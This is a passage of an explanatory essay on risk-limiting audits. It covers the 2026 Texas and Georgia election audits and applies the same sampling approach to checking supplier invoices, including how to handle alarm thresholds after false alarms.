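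Georgia's much larger audit covered 20 contests with a risk limit of 5%, and officials counted 1,050,204 ballots by hand. According to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), the hand count matched the reported results in 99.98% of about 1.5 million checks, each of one ballot in one contest. Officials attributed the roughly 300 mismatches to ordinary hand-counting error.

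Officials in both Texas and Georgia rolled 20 ten-sided dice to start the random selection (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026; WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026). The dice matter because an adversary who controls the random numbers can get an audit to approve the wrong winner.

Critics of the Texas audit called for a hand count of every ballot. Radcliffe quotes one who wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and another who objected that the audit looks at only a fraction of the votes. The second objection is weak because the Senate race under audit had a margin of 12 points, and at a 5% risk limit the ballot-polling test would take a little over 400 ballots on average to confirm such a result. The critics also asked for records of who had handled the ballots and for checks on voters' eligibility. Those demands are harder to dismiss,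 because examining a sample of ballots doesn't show who handled them or whether the voters were eligible.

The work an audit takes depends heavily on the method. Georgia's auditors count whole batches of ballots, which is simple to organize but requires counting many ballots. Stark (2023) calculates that the state's 2022 audit, which covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, would have needed only about 1,300 with his method ONEAudit, which lets auditors check single cards even where the machines report only group totals. But finding single cards among millions in storage is slow, so the time needed would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of cards.

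### Relying on the paper

A risk-limiting audit checks the result against the paper ballots, so it generally can't detect that the ballots themselves are wrong. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) recommends a separate compliance audit first, to check that the ballots are complete and that nobody has altered them. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence of this, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater".

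Auditors also need an accurate list of where the ballots are stored. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) deals with mistakes in this list. If auditors draw a ballot that is listed but missing from its box, they treat it as the worst possible evidence against the announced winner. An adversary then can't help the announced winner by removing ballots from the box. Financial auditors follow a similar rule for items they can't examine, and also consider whether the reason casts doubt on anyone's honesty.

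Georgia officials and election researchers disagree about which paper records to trust. Most Georgia voters use a machine that prints their choices. After a runoff in June 2026, the state compared 1,111,856 ballot images with the count and found 23 discrepancies, all on hand-marked ballots. The secretary of state concluded that hand-marked ballots are riskier, according to The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026). Lindeman and Stark prefer hand-marked ballots because voters may not check what a machine has printed.

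The Georgia figures show only that scanners read printed marks more reliably than handwritten ones. If a machine had printed the wrong candidate and the voter hadn't noticed, the image and the count would still have agreed. A few unintentional discrepancies are also easier for a risk-limiting audit to handle than a wrong vote on paper, which it can't detect.

### Using the method outside elections

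The same approach can work elsewhere if the overseer has a trustworthy record to compare with, can state the harm as a number and has a fallback that corrects the result. The department could compare invoices with warehouse records and agreed prices. The harm would be a loss of 200,000 dollars in a month, and the fallback would be to check all 10,000 invoices before paying any.

Suppose the auditors draw each invoice with probability proportional to the most that an error in it could cost. These maximum losses add up to 10.5 million dollars across all 10,000 invoices, so a loss of 200,000 dollars is 1.9% of the total. The auditors start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 1.0095 for each correct invoice. For a wrong invoice, they multiply by 1.0095 minus half the fraction of its maximum loss that the error would cost, so an invoice that is wrong by the full amount roughly halves the score.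 If the true loss is exactly 200,000 dollars, the average multiplier is 1, as in a tied election, so the auditors can again stop when the score reaches 20 with a 5% risk limit.

About 317 correct invoices in a row are enough to reach 20. If 1% of the invoices drawn contain honest mistakes, each wrong by a fifth of the maximum, the audit takes about 355 draws on average. Each invoice that is wrong by the full amount adds about 72 draws. Honest mistakes make the audit slightly longer but don't set off an alarm. The auditors don't have to distinguish them from errors an adversary chose, but they do have to recognize every error they come across.

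Elections suit this method because there is time between the vote and the day the winner takes office. Colorado finished its audit before the deadline for counties to approve their final tallies. The department could create a similar delay by holding all payments until the audit ends. If it pays invoices as they arrive, a dishonest supplier could disappear with the money, and a full check would then only measure the loss.

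Some harm is done before any audit can stop it. An intruder can use a security hole as soon as the code is running, and nobody can make stolen data secret again. In such cases, the overseer has to check each item before it takes effect or limit what a single item can do. Like other sampling methods, this one also saves little work if a single error can do the harm.

### Changing a threshold after an alarm

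An alarm that turns out to have an innocent explanation creates pressure to raise the threshold. Suppose the count alarm goes off at 134 errors, staff blame a confusing new form, and the manager raises the threshold from 130 to 135. After six such episodes the threshold is 160. An adversary can then add about 60 errors a month without setting off the alarm, instead of 30, although nobody decided to allow that many.

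The overseer should require evidence for the explanation, preferably from someone with no stake in it. AS 2810 similarly requires auditors to corroborate management's explanations of significant unusual amounts. The explanation should excuse only the errors it accounts for. If staff can trace 20 of the 134 errors to the form, the department should fix the form, enter the other 114 in the running total and leave the threshold unchanged. Chance is a poor explanation for repeated alarms, because an honest department would have two in the same year only about once in 3,000 years.

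If the natural error rate has risen, the overseer may need a higher threshold. As with any new baseline, it should calculate the threshold from work that an adversary couldn't touch and compare it with the original. If the new threshold would allow more chosen errors than the company can tolerate, the department should add audits before adopting it.

Only someone who doesn't have to investigate the alarms should approve a higher threshold, and only at a review scheduled in advance. Before approving it, that person can apply it to the results of earlier planted-error tests and count how many more errors the monitor would have missed. The overseer can lower a threshold at any time. Election auditors also have to be careful about changing their plans midway. According to *PROVIDENCE*, an earlier method, MINERVA, has been proven to respect the risk limit in audits where officials fix the schedule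 of rounds before drawing any ballots.

A finding should stay on file after staff have cleared it. In the supplier example, two self-serving errors leave the probability of dishonesty at 45%, and a third should lead the department to reopen the first two. If the department then confirms that the errors were deliberate, it should search that supplier's older invoices. It should also vary what it checks, since the supplier may have learned which items usually get attention. PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* suggests testing items outside the customary selection and making some checks without notice.

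If staff still can't keep up with the alarms, the overseer can have them investigate a random half instead of raising the threshold to halve the number of alarms. Both options take the same amount of work, but a higher threshold creates a range of scores that nobody investigates, and an adversary who finds that range can use it every time. With random selection, every item above the current threshold has a 50% chance of being investigated, and staff can always investigate the alarms with the most money at stake.
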